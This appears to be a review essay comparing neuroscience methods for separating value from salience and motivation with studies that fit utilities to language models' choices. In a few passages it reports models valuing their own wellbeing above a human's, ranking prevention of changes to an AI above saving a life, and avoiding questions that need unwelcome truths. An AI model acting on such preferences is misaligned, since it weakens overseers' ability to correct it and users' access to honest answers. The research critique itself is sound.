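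Researchers can also intervene more precisely on a language model than they can with an electrode. When the Anthropic researchers strengthened a positive emotion pattern while the model read about an activity, the model became more likely to choose that activity. So the pattern can affect choices, which a correlation could not establish. But the pattern might affect them by changing what the model takes the text to describe. If researchers strengthen a pattern for joy while the model reads "dinner with a colleague", the model may represent a more enjoyable dinner without changing its preferences between dinners. Researchers could check this by asking the model to describe the dinner under the same intervention. If the description becomes more cheerful, the intervention has changed the option as the model understands it, and the change in choice is no evidence that the pattern encodes value.

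## Separating value from attention, motivation and movement

A monkey that has drunk its fill of grape juice values the juice less, although the bar on the screen has not changed. The monkey probably also pays less attention to the bar, is less aroused by it and works less hard for the juice. A cell that followed any of these changes could track the exchange rate as well as a value cell would. *Impact of appetitive and aversive outcomes on brain responses* (Bissonette, Gentry and colleagues, 2014) raises this problem for earlier satiety experiments. When orbitofrontal cells fire less for a food the monkey has had enough of, the change may reflect a drop in either the food's value or the monkey's motivation.

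### Reward tasks that are also attention tasks

In 2004 the neuroscientist John Maunsell argued that many experiments change reward and attention together, so nobody can tell which one a cell responds to. *The role of prefrontal catecholamines in attention and working memory* explains the objection by comparing two typical tasks. In a reward task, the experimenter places one picture inside a cell's response field, the part of the scene to which the cell responds, and another outside it. If the cell fires more when the picture in its field promises more juice, researchers report a value signal. In an attention task, the monkey has to watch one of several pictures for a change. If the cell fires more when the watched picture is in its field, researchers report an attention signal. But the monkey earns its juice only or mainly from the watched picture, so changing the juice also moves the monkey's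 attention, and moving its attention also changes which picture is worth more.

A well-designed task can separate attention from value. In *Single trial neuronal activity dynamics of attentional intensity*, Ghosh and Maunsell (2021) recorded from V4, a visual area of the monkey's brain, and distinguished how intensely the animal was attending from the reward it expected and the movement it made. The cells' firing represented the intensity of attention well and the immediate reward poorly. Orbitofrontal cells need a different test, because their supposed value signal may reflect attention or motivation.

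### Large rewards and large penalties

An agent will work hard both to get something good and to avoid something bad, so researchers can separate value from motivation by comparing trials that offer a large reward, trials that threaten a large penalty, and neutral trials with little at stake. Value is highest in reward trials, lower in neutral trials and lowest in penalty trials, while motivation is high in both reward and penalty trials and low in neutral ones. The table shows how a cell should fire depending on what it encodes. For a cell that fires less as the quantity it encodes rises, "high" and "low" are swapped.

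| What the cell encodes | Large reward | Neutral | Large penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | High | Middle | Low |
| Motivation, arousal or salience | High | Low | High |
| Reward only | High | Low | Low |
| Penalty only | Low | Low | High |

Matthew Roesch, one of Bissonette's co-authors, ran this experiment on monkeys with Carl Olson. Each trial began with two cues. One showed whether success would earn 1 drop of juice or 3, and the other showed whether failure would bring a time-out of 1 second or 8. The monkey had to keep looking at a central spot, remember where to look next, and move its eyes there once the spot disappeared. Large-reward trials had the small penalty, large-penalty trials had the small reward, and neutral trials had the small reward and the small penalty.

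The monkeys chose large rewards more often than small ones and avoided large penalties more than small ones, which confirms how they ranked the trials by value. They also looked away from the spot less often, made fewer errors and responded faster on both large-reward and large-penalty trials than on neutral ones. The design depends on this second result because it requires the large penalty, a long time-out, to raise motivation as the large reward does.

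The average firing rate of 176 orbitofrontal neurons was highest when the cues signalled a large reward and lowest when they signalled a large penalty, as expected if the neurons tracked value. Roesch and Olson also recorded from 135 neurons in the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements. Their average rate was higher for both large rewards and large penalties than for neutral trials, as expected if they tracked motivation. The increase lasted from the cues until the monkey moved its eyes, and it appeared in cells selective for the direction of the movement. Roesch and Olson therefore attributed it to stronger preparation of the movement instead of general arousal. The table lists the same prediction for both explanations, so it could not have distinguished them on its own.

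A measurement that averages over many cells, such as a brain scan, can track value even if no single cell does. Suppose half of the cells fire 4 spikes a second faster for a large reward and don't respond to penalties, while the other half fire 4 spikes a second slower for a large penalty and don't respond to rewards. The average rises by 2 spikes a second for the reward and falls by 2 for the penalty. This matters because the brain may process penalties separately from rewards. Bissonette and colleagues cite orbitofrontal cells that signal an expected unpleasant outcome, and recordings in which one part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex was more active for rewards and another for punishments. Roesch and Olson showed an orbitofrontal cell that fired most for a large reward and least for a large penalty, so some cells combine the two, but one example doesn't establish how common such cells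 are.

Averaging does protect against cells with arbitrary responses. Such a cell's responses to the three kinds of trial would fall in order of value one time in three. Otherwise, its response to neutral trials would be the highest or lowest of the three, which looks like motivation. These responses would tend to cancel out across many cells, so they are unlikely to explain the opposite averages in the two regions.

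### Rats, quinine and dopamine

Bissonette, Roesch and colleagues adapted the design to rats. One odour signalled a large reward for a correct response, and a second signalled a small reward. A third signalled a small reward for a correct response and bitter quinine for a wrong one. A light on the left or right then showed which well to visit. Rats were faster and more accurate when they could win a large reward or risked quinine than when they could win a small reward with no risk of quinine.

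The researchers found cells of both kinds in the ventral striatum. Cells that fired more for both the odour and the reward mostly followed value. Cells that fired more for the odour but less when the reward arrived were better described by motivation. The researchers measured the response to the odour before either light came on, when the rat did not yet know which way to go. So the motivation signal can't have been a plan to move left or right, though it could have been a general readiness to move. One of the value cells kept firing after errors, when no reward came, so it was not simply responding to the taste or the act of drinking.

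Dopamine neurons also seem to come in two kinds. Some fire more for cues that predict reward and less for cues that predict a puff of air to the eye. Others fire more for both than for neutral cues, as they would if they signalled salience. In the auction where monkeys bid for juice, the responses of 73 dopamine neurons correlated with the bids. But every picture in that auction predicted a reward, so a salience cell would also have responded more when the monkey bid more. Adding a picture that predicted an air puff would show which of the 73 were value cells.

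### The dispute over parietal neurons

Glimcher's defence of value relies partly on recordings from the lateral intraparietal area, a part of the parietal cortex where cells fire in proportion to the reward a monkey expects from a particular eye movement. Many researchers concluded that these cells encode the value of the movement and help the monkey choose. But when every outcome is good, a more valuable movement is also a more important one, so the firing could reflect importance instead of value.

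Leathers and Olson (2012) added penalties, having animals choose between pictures that stood for a large or small reward or a large or small penalty. The animals chose by value, taking the large reward over the small one and the small penalty over the large one. But the parietal cells fired most for pictures that signalled either a large reward or a large penalty. Leathers and Olson concluded that the cells encode how salient a picture is, and that other regions determine whether it is good or bad.

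William Newsome and colleagues objected that Leathers and Olson had drawn a conclusion about the whole trial from a brief interval at its start. A cell might respond to salience when the pictures appear and to value once the monkey starts to decide. They also pointed out that Leathers and Olson had not found the sustained firing before an eye movement, during the delay, that many laboratories consider typical of the area, so the task might not have engaged the usual process of choosing, or the electrodes might have picked up a different population of cells.

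As Bissonette and colleagues recount, Leathers and Olson replied that nobody had challenged their main finding, the stronger response to larger penalties. They added that this response occurred while the monkey was deciding, and in cells that did fire across the delay. They argued that the result at least shows that encoding value is not a general function of the parietal cortex. This claim is narrower than their original one and leaves open whether the cells encode value later in the trial or in other tasks.

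Leathers continued the work in a doctoral dissertation, *Representation of Value and Salience in the Primate Brain* (2015). In the reward and penalty task, cells in the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, fired more for larger rewards and less for larger penalties, as expected if they encode value. Leathers then made the pictures for large and small rewards look nearly identical, so that the better one could not automatically capture the monkey's attention. The monkeys still chose well. The parietal cells showed no early reward signal and only a weak one later, and the number that responded to reward was no greater than expected by chance. The amygdala signal was stronger and came earlier than the parietal one.

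The early amygdala signal shows that the brain had distinguished the pictures in time for an early parietal response, though the information may have reached the parietal cortex later. This makes it less likely that the parietal signal disappeared just because the pictures took longer to tell apart. The experiment therefore strengthens the case that the *early* parietal response depends on salience. It provides less evidence about other tasks, in which the pictures are easy to distinguish and the parietal signal is strong.

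Other studies have ruled out simpler explanations without settling the dispute. Wu, Chen and Cai (2022), in *Neuronal Response to Reward and Luminance in Macaque LIP During Saccadic Choice*, showed monkeys two sets of squares, each square worth 0.125 ml of water. They varied brightness independently of the number of squares, with bright squares about 20 times as luminous as dim ones. Making an offer bright affected choices about as much as adding 2 per cent more water. Across 308 parietal neurons, responses to reward and brightness matched this pattern of choice well. In a control task with the same squares, the monkey had to match a colour, and every correct response earned the same amount of water. One example cell followed the number of squares only when they stood for water.

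So conspicuous pictures are not the source of the parietal reward signal. But Wu and colleagues used no penalties, and a picture that promises more water is salient for that reason alone. They also recorded from every cell they encountered instead of choosing typical ones. Of the 179 cells they tested on remembered eye movements, only about a fifth were selective for location at any stage of the task. Researchers may therefore disagree about what is typical of the area partly because they select cells differently.

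*Neural Correlates of Temporal Credit Assignment in the Parietal Lobe* describes 96 cells that did have selective delay activity, and a way to separate value from movement. Monkeys usually look towards the better target, so a cell that fires for a leftward movement will seem to prefer whatever target is better on the left. But the monkeys sometimes chose the worse target. The researchers could therefore fit each cell's firing rate with

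firing rate = b₀ + b₁ × direction + b₂ × value,

where direction and value are each coded as 0 or 1. The better target was sometimes inside the cell's response field and sometimes opposite it. If the monkeys had never made mistakes, their eyes would always have moved to wherever the better target was, and the fit could not have told the two effects apart. The fit distinguishes a value effect from the direction of the movement, but not from salience, since the better target is also the more important one.

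### Scoring salience in the scanner

Zhang, Fanning and colleagues (2017), in *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category*, put numbers on both value and salience. They scanned 18 people who saw cues for pleasant faces, electric shocks to the ankle, monetary gains or monetary losses. Each outcome came in four sizes; the gains, for example, were $1, $5, $20 and $100. People received the outcome on a third of the trials and rated how pleasant each cue was from 1 to 9. The researchers used the rating as the measure of value and computed salience as

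salience = (rating − 5)²,

the squared distance from the neutral point. Ratings of 1, 5 and 9 therefore have saliences of 16, 0 and 16. In an experiment with only rewards, ratings might run evenly from 5 to 9, and value and salience would correlate at 0.96. With ratings spread evenly from 1 to 9, the correlation is zero.

Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rose with value and showed no significant effect of salience. Activity in the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex followed salience. The ventral striatum followed both, as in the rats. Part of the left parietal cortex followed value, with weaker evidence that it also followed salience, but a scanner combines the activity of too many cells for this to resolve the argument about monkeys. People rated the cues instead of choosing between them, which kept signals of choice out of the data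 but meant that value was measured by what they reported.

The formula also assumes that a rating of 5 is neutral for everyone. Suppose someone's neutral point is really 4. Their true salience is

(rating − 4)² = (rating − 5)² + 2 × rating − 9,

so a region that followed only salience would also appear to rise with value. The opposite error occurs if people find losses more arousing than equally large gains, because a salience region would then seem to respond *negatively* to value. Estimating each person's neutral point and the strength of their arousal separately, for example from sweating or pupil size, would be a useful check.

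Motivation also depends on whether effort can change the outcome. Bissonette and colleagues describe an experiment by Jeffrey Cooper and Brian Knutson on the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum. When people had to press a button in time to win money or avoid losing it, the region responded more to gain cues and loss cues than to neutral cues. When the outcome was certain whatever they did, it responded more to gains than to losses. Its activity therefore seemed to track salience in the first condition and value in the second.

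This comparison could also solve a problem with the table. If a cell responded equally to value and motivation, both effects would increase its firing for a large reward but cancel out for a large penalty, so it would look exactly like a cell that responds only to reward. If the experimenter made the outcomes certain, the effect of motivation should shrink, and the mixed cell should start to fire less for penalties than for neutral outcomes. A cell that ignores penalties would not change in this way.

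### Risk and cued attention

Salience can also be tested without penalties. In *Economic risk coding by single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex*, O'Neill and Schultz (2015) used cues that each offered two amounts of juice with equal probability. The average amount was always the same, but the risk, meaning the gap between the two amounts, varied. Monkeys preferred the riskier cues and responded to them faster. Other cues signalled a guaranteed amount, which also varied. Since both risk and amount made a cue more salient, a neuron that encodes salience should respond to both. Of 126 orbitofrontal neurons, 16 responded to risk and 42 to the guaranteed amount, but only 7 responded to both, about as many as expected if the two responses were unrelated.

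O'Neill and Schultz conclude that most of these cells don't encode salience, but the same argument applies to subjective value. These monkeys liked risk, so riskier cues had more subjective value as well as more salience. A cell that followed subjective value should therefore also have responded to both kinds of cue. Most of the cells that followed the certain amount may instead encode how much juice to expect, unless the effect of risk on value was too small to detect in their firing.

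In a test of spatial attention, Zhang, Xie and Yang cued monkeys to attend to one of two pictures. The monkeys had to detect a change in brightness, usually in the cued picture. A correct response earned the juice associated with one of the two pictures, chosen at random, so attending to the better picture brought no advantage. One monkey detected 94 per cent of changes in the cued picture and 90 per cent in the other, and responded about 10 milliseconds faster to the cued one. The researchers could also check that the monkeys were following the cue by reading the location of attention from 406 neurons in another part of the prefrontal cortex.

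Of the 349 orbitofrontal neurons recorded, 126 were selective for value. As value rose, 73 of these fired more and 53 fired less. The two checks on attention strengthen the evidence that these cells mostly followed the picture with the larger reward, wherever the monkey was attending. But that result also complicates the idea that the cells encode what the monkey stands to gain. If one picture promises 0.6 ml and the other 0.2 ml, a correct response earns 0.4 ml on average. If both promise 0.6 ml, it earns 0.6 ml. The cells responded similarly to both kinds of pair, so the less rewarding picture had little effect on them. They seem to encode the value of the most rewarding picture in view rather than the average reward for a correct response.

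Hayden and Niv maintain that researchers cannot fully control covert attention, which shifts without eye movement. Zhang, Xie and Yang measured covert attention instead of assuming where it was, which weakens this objection but doesn't remove it. A monkey can divide its attention between two places, or attend briefly to the better picture before returning to the cued one, and averages over many trials may miss this. Hayden and Niv also warn that each added control makes a task less natural. An animal that has learned to ignore juice when deciding where to attend may not process value as it would when looking for food.

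### No measure of value apart from behaviour

Hayden and Niv's deepest objection would remain even if researchers perfectly controlled for attention and motivation. Suppose researchers found cells whose firing tracked the value inferred from choices as closely as possible. These cells might still encode preference instead of value. To find out, researchers would need a case in which an agent's preference changed while the option's value stayed the same. No such case exists if preference and value never diverge, and if they do diverge, researchers can no longer use preference to measure value and have no other standard. Hayden and Niv call this lack of an external frame of reference for calibrating value the *neuroeconomic relativity problem*.

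If value just summarizes what an agent would choose, as the behavioural reading of preference holds, there is little left to solve. The problem is real for anyone who thinks value is a separate quantity in the brain that causes preference. The best reply is that researchers can measure a quantity without an independent standard if different ways of measuring it agree. Early physicists could not check a thermometer against the true temperature, but they could compare thermometers filled with different liquids. Researchers could similarly test whether the value inferred from a monkey's choices also predicts its bids and how long it will work at a lever, and whether the activity of the same cells varies with all three. Hayden and Niv would answer that different measures of preference often disagree. Such disagreements are evidence against a single stored value, but they also show that researchers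 can test the idea from behaviour alone.

The reward and penalty design needs even less, only that preference and response speed differ in how they rank the trials. Monkeys prefer a neutral trial to one with a large penalty, but they respond faster when the penalty is large, so a signal cannot rise with both preference and speed. The design therefore separates the quantity that guides choice from the effects of having a lot at stake well, and in the orbitofrontal cortex the averages from monkeys and the scans of people agree. It sorts individual cells much less well, and it cannot separate attention from arousal or motivation, because all three rise with both large rewards and large penalties.

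Combining the design with satiety would test individual cells more strictly. A time-out is bad mainly because it delays the next drink, so it should matter less to a monkey that is no longer thirsty. When the cues signal a long time-out, a value cell's firing relative to neutral trials should therefore rise once the monkey is sated, and a motivation cell's should fall. A cell that responds only to the appearance of the cues should show no change.

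## Fitting utilities to the choices of language models

A language model can answer thousands of questions without getting full, so researchers can collect far more choices from it than from a monkey. They can also start a new conversation for each question, so that no choice affects the next and the model's values don't drift during the session. But they have to describe every option in words, and the wording can affect the choice.

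### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, introduced the procedure that later studies have mostly copied or criticised. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed these in pairs to 23 models, asked each model which outcome it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions in both orders and counted how often the model chose each outcome. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they used an algorithm to select the pairs likely to be most informative.

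They then fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which each outcome has its own amount of noise:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)).

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, and σ measures how much that utility varies from one answer to the next. The fit was tested by using the utilities to predict which outcome the model would choose more often in pairs left out of the fitting.

These predictions were more accurate for larger models, which also chose more decisively and more consistently. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1 per cent. Larger models' utilities for gambles were also closer to the average utility of the possible results. This held even when the model had to work out the probabilities itself, as when it compared a party's victory in an election with victories by individual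 candidates. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

The evidence for coherence is good, but coherent answers need not express values. A model that ranked the outcomes by how pleasant they sounded would also produce few cycles. The models never received what they chose, so their answers are stated preferences, as Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge.

Their most striking result concerns exchange rates. They asked models to choose between different numbers of lives saved in different countries, and fitted a curve for each country:

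U(N) = a × ln(N) + b,

where N is the number of lives. According to these curves, GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life. The curves for wellbeing implied that it valued its own above that of a middle-class American.

A large exchange rate can come from strong favouritism or from weak sensitivity to numbers. If a is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is exp((b_Japan − b_US)/a). When a is 0.2 and the gap between the b's is 0.46, the rate is 10. But if every σ is 1, a model with these utilities would choose to save Japanese lives over an equal number of American lives only 63 per cent of the time, and 20 people over 10 from the *same* country only 54 per cent of the time. If a were 1 and the gap were the same, the exchange rate would be 1.6. The rate of 10 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the model's choices depend on the number of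 lives.

### The same question in a school essay

Mazeika and colleagues found that their results held when they translated or rephrased the prompts or added unrelated text. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the purpose of the choice. They asked five models to choose between 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no stated purpose. The models could reason briefly before choosing.

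The overall ranking hardly changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, because most outcomes beat or lose to most others in any context. Nuclear war, for example, ranks low in all of them. But 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one of the ten pairs of contexts. The rate for a single pair was 22 per cent. Rankings within a category were least stable for animals, human lives and the model's own preservation. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other three contexts.

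Trhlik and colleagues also report that, for the median pair of outcomes, the highest of the five exchange rates was 2.47 times the lowest. These rates are ratios of utilities, so they depend on where the scale's zero is set, which choices alone do not determine. If two outcomes have utilities of 4 and 2, their ratio is 2, but adding 1 to both reduces it to 1.67. Trhlik and colleagues fixed the zero by including "no change" among the outcomes. This is sensible, but the ratio can still vary widely when an outcome is barely better or worse than no change.

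A ratio of utilities is also different from the exchange rate in Mazeika and colleagues' work, which is the number of American lives with the same utility as one Japanese life. On a logarithmic curve, a small change in utility can correspond to a large change in that number. The factor of 2.47 shows that the fitted utilities depend on context, but we can't tell from it how much the figure of 10 American lives would change.

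A model may value a life differently when it writes a school essay, or it may choose what it expects a teacher to approve of. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot tell which of these explains why the model's choices change with the context. Either explanation makes it risky to treat utilities measured without a context as the model's values in general.

### Making the model do the task

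In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offered 20 models from ten companies a choice between two tasks. The model had to write "A" or "B" on the first line of its reply and then start the task it had chosen. They compare this to experiments in which people receive the option they pick and so have a reason to choose honestly. That reason applies to a model only if it matters to the model which task it performs. A monkey that chooses juice becomes less thirsty, but a dull task has no effect on a model's next conversation. The design still rules out one kind of empty answer, in which a model names one task and does the other.

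Wang and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model with an added term for position. They report the scores on the Elo scale, which chess players use for ratings. If task A scores d points more than task B, the model should choose A with probability

P(A) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A gap of 200 points means A wins 76 per cent of the time, a gap of 400 means 91 per cent, and a gap of 600 means 97 per cent.

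The position term was essential. When Llama 3.3 70B chose between two occupational tasks, listing a task first gave it an advantage of 964 points, or odds of 257 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the task listed second by 639 points. Models that reasoned before answering had much smaller position biases on average.

Asking in both orders and pooling the answers, as Mazeika and colleagues did, would not correct a bias this large. Suppose Llama prefers one task to another by 200 points. It would choose the preferred task 99.9 per cent of the time when that task came first and 1.2 per cent when it came second. The pooled rate is 50.5 per cent, which implies a gap of only 4 points. The position term can recover the full 200 points only if the bias is the same for every pair, and even then the estimate depends on the roughly one choice in a hundred that goes against the bias.

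### Tedium

To test whether language models are averse to tedium, Wang and colleagues had them choose between a shorter version of a task and a longer one with twice as many items. Three tasks were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). Because a metaphor takes more words than a Roman numeral, they compared the tasks at similar output lengths.

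Models generally chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious. This difference tended to be larger in more capable models. Its correlation with capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering. Among the nine that never do, the correlation was 0.58 and not statistically significant. A wish to write less can't explain the difference, since the comparison holds length constant.

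But the tedious tasks also differ from the creative ones in having right answers. Every extra temperature is another chance to make a mistake, especially as the models were told not to show their working. A model that avoids errors would therefore choose the short list of temperatures, but would have no such reason to choose the short list of metaphors. Researchers could separate the two explanations by adding dull tasks that are hard to get wrong, such as copying a word 80 times, and creative tasks with strict rules, such as writing sentences that avoid a particular letter.

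### "Leisure"

For a second experiment, Wang and colleagues took 180 real questions from Quora, in nine categories such as troubleshooting and relationship advice. They added 20 artificial questions, which they labeled "leisure". To make these, they first told models to write essays on topics of their choice. Most of the essays were contemplative, on themes such as memory, attention and silence. Llama 3.3 70B then read essays of this kind and wrote questions that could have prompted them.

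Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions to every other category, often by hundreds of points. The gap between a model's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring categories was typically over 600 points. Troubleshooting and explanations of concepts came next, while ethical judgements and product recommendations scored low for all 20 models.

Wang and colleagues infer that models seek leisure, but the way they built the questions allows other explanations. For example, the language model Llama wrote the leisure questions and people wrote the rest, so models may prefer machine-written text. The researchers tried to prevent this by telling Llama to imitate the casual, untidy style of real questions. Since models otherwise preferred well-written questions, this style probably made them less likely to choose the leisure questions.

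The subject matter could also explain the preference. One question, made from an essay about fungi, was what is so special about them. It could easily have gone under "concept explanation", the second most popular category. A leisure question is also unlikely to require a judgement on somebody's marriage or a recommendation that might be wrong.

The questions also come from text that models readily produce, so a model that favours questions with more predictable answers would choose them whether or not writing such essays is anything like leisure. A useful control would be to make questions in the same way from models' answers to ordinary requests, such as troubleshooting. If models liked those questions just as much, the way the questions were made would explain the preference better than the contemplative content does.

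### Unwelcome truths and disputed labels

Wang and colleagues also asked which features of a question make models more or less likely to choose it. The 20 models labelled 514 questions on 15 features, including how obscene a question was and whether an honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. The researchers then estimated the effect of each feature with the others held constant. A high rating for unwelcome truth lowered a question's score by 310 points, which reduces its chance of being chosen over an otherwise similar question from 50 to 14 per cent. Explicit obscenity lowered the score by 463 points, and a high potential to be helpful raised it by 204.

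The labels are uncertain. The models' agreement was 0.57 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement on unwelcome truth was also 0.57, and agreement on individual features ranged from 0.30 for ambiguity to 0.82 for obscenity and cultural specificity.

The main analysis uses each model's own labels to explain its choices. Wang and colleagues report that a model strongly avoided questions whose answers it had labelled unwelcome truths, even when other models disagreed with the label, and they think this strengthens their claim. But a model might find a question awkward for some other reason, which could lead it both to avoid the question and to label the answer unwelcome. Using the most common label among all 20 models reduces this problem. The aversion to unwelcome truths remained with these shared labels, although the estimates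 from the two labelling methods correlated at only 0.64 across all features.

Wang and colleagues call the aversion "covert sycophancy" because a model that once flattered its users might now avoid questions that require bad news. This term goes further than the experiment supports. The model always had another question to answer, so the results show which question it takes first, but not that it would stay silent or soften the truth if it had only one. The questions may also differ in ways that the 15 features don't capture. A stricter test would use pairs of questions that differ only in a fact that determines the answer, such as requests to assess two otherwise identical business plans, one with healthy sales and one with hardly any.

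The preference for well-written questions creates a similar problem for comparisons between subjects. In a third experiment, models chose between tasks from GDPval, a set of realistic work assignments from 44 occupations. They liked professional, scientific and technical work most and real estate least. Wang and colleagues say that the aversion to real estate has no obvious source in training. But there were only 20 tasks from each sector, and the real estate tasks might be longer, vaguer or less well written. Rewriting them in the style of the technical tasks would show whether the aversion is to the subject. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their results could be caused by features that happen to accompany their labels.

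### Which models are more coherent

More capable models also produced fewer cycles in these experiments, as Mazeika and colleagues had found with stated preferences. Position bias accounts for some of this. Wang and colleagues showed each pair in a random order, so a model that always took the first option would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three, the same rate as choosing by coin toss. When they excluded the models with strong position biases, the correlation between capability and cycles on the occupational tasks weakened to −0.25 and was no longer significant. On the Quora questions, the correlation remained at −0.60.

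Wang and colleagues reply that choices that depend on position are incoherent whatever the cause. The choices are incoherent, but this doesn't show that weaker models rank the tasks themselves less consistently. Wang and colleagues also find that more capable models have stronger preferences, but the Bradley–Terry model assumes a fixed amount of noise, so a wider spread of scores may mean only that these models choose less randomly.

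One later result is harder to attribute to the wording of the tasks. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of one model on documents that described AI users as mostly kind or mostly exploitative. They then used Wang and colleagues' method to offer tasks that benefited the user, a third party, the model or nobody. The preference for helping the user over a third party was 1.57 on the fitted scale in the original model and 0.15 after training on documents about exploitative users. The training changed the model rather than the tasks, much as satiety changed the monkeys, so a fixed attraction to the wording cannot explain the drop. The pattern was less clear in a second model.

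Anthropic has published its models' task preferences in *system cards*, the reports developers release with new models. According to Wang and colleagues, the cards for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos cover five dimensions: harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency. Because the cards describe only Claude models, they cannot show which preferences are common to models from different companies. Trhlik and colleagues report that, according to the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, preferences shifted substantially depending on who asked and how, although this was tested only in a narrow scenario about the model's welfare.

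### Equal, depends or neither

All of these experiments force the model to choose. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) also let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends". In what they call stated choices, the model said which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, mattered more. In revealed choices, it chose between actions in detailed dilemmas where such values conflicted. They measured how well the two resulting rankings of 16 values agreed.

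The result depended heavily on whether models could give neutral answers. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the rankings was about 0.2 when the model had to choose in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could give a neutral answer to the abstract questions but still had to choose in the dilemmas. When models could give neutral answers in both settings, the correlation for many of them fell to zero or below.

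Neutral answers explain these changes. In the abstract questions, models gave neutral answers between 48 and 100 per cent of the time. Mahajan and colleagues left these answers out of the rankings, which removed comparisons where a forced answer would have been little better than a guess. When they did the same for the dilemmas, some models had so few definite choices left that their rankings meant little. The low correlation in that case is therefore weak evidence that models act against their stated values.

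The label "revealed" is also doubtful here, because the dilemmas were hypothetical and the models faced no consequences from their choices. By the usual definition, both rankings are stated preferences, one about values in general and the other about particular cases. Wang and colleagues make the same objection to an earlier study that compared general moral questions with imagined trolley cases.

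Researchers should also treat "equal" and "depends" differently. "Equal" means the model claims to be indifferent, and researchers can test this by making one option slightly better, as an experimenter could add a few drops to one of a monkey's two drinks. "Depends" may be the right answer to a vague question. Whether truthfulness matters more than privacy, for example, depends on what the truth is and whose privacy is at stake. In that case, the researcher should add the missing details and ask again.

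The scale has no natural zero unless the model can give a third answer, "neither". Real estate tasks score below zero in Wang and colleagues' results, which means only that models like them less than the average task on offer. A model might be glad to do all the tasks or might prefer to do none. If the researcher offered the option of doing no task, its score would mark the point below which the model would rather not work. The "no change" outcome in Trhlik and colleagues' study provides such a zero for states of the world. A zero for tasks would need careful interpretation, because developers train models to help and may have made them reluctant to decline any harmless request.

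### Reading preferences from token probabilities

Before a language model writes each *token*, a word or part of a word, it computes a score called a *logit* for every token it could write next. The softmax rule turns these scores into probabilities:

P(A) / P(B) = exp((logit_A − logit_B) / τ),

where τ is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the output is. If the logit for "A" is 1 higher than the logit for "B", the model will answer "A" 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88 per cent at 0.5, assuming it gives one of those two answers.

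Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that this is the logit choice rule, with the logits in place of utilities and the temperature in place of noise. An economist has to estimate a person's utilities from many choices, but a researcher with access to a model's internals can read the logits after running it once. Reading the logits is more precise than sampling answers, since 100 samples would leave a typical error of about 4 percentage points in the 73 per cent figure. It also works when the model is nearly certain, whereas a hundred identical answers can't show how large the gap between the logits is.

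The match with the choice rule is exact, but it is not by itself evidence about preferences. The logit belongs to the letter "A" in a particular prompt, not to the option it labels. It reflects a utility only if it follows the option when the letter, the position and the other options change. Buchanan and Foster tested this with 12 models choosing between investments with different average returns and risks. When they could not see a model's logits, they estimated the same quantities from repeated answers.

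The models did well on the requirements about the investments themselves. They almost never chose an investment that was worse in both return and risk, they ranked investments transitively, and their choices changed smoothly as the returns and risks changed. All were risk averse, to different degrees.

They did worse on two other requirements. One is that the same investment should get the same score under any label. The other is the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*: adding a third option should not change the odds between the first two. The softmax rule guarantees this when the logits are fixed, because the third logit does not appear in those odds. But the third option is part of the prompt, so adding it can change the other two logits. Adding an investment that nobody should choose could therefore change how strongly a model preferred one investment to another. The order of preference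 usually stayed the same unless the model was close to indifferent.

These results support using token probabilities to rank options, but not treating a logit gap of a given size as a fixed difference in utility. The method also suits only models that answer immediately. A model that reasons first may settle on an option before it reaches the answer, and the final logits will then show near certainty even if another run would have reached the opposite conclusion. Researchers have to sample the whole reply many times to measure how often such a model chooses each option.

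### One ranking or several

Every fit so far assumes that a model has one ranking of the options and follows it with some noise. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that a model may have several. Suppose that it uses three rankings equally often: A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so the model's majority choices form a cycle. Voting theorists have long known that groups of consistent voters can produce such cycles.

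Chawla and colleagues asked seven models to make pairwise choices in four tasks: which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city was larger and which isotope had the longer half-life. They first tested a condition called *strong stochastic transitivity*. If a model usually chooses A over B and B over C, it should choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The models violated this condition more than sampling error could explain, even when the wording and order of the question stayed the same.

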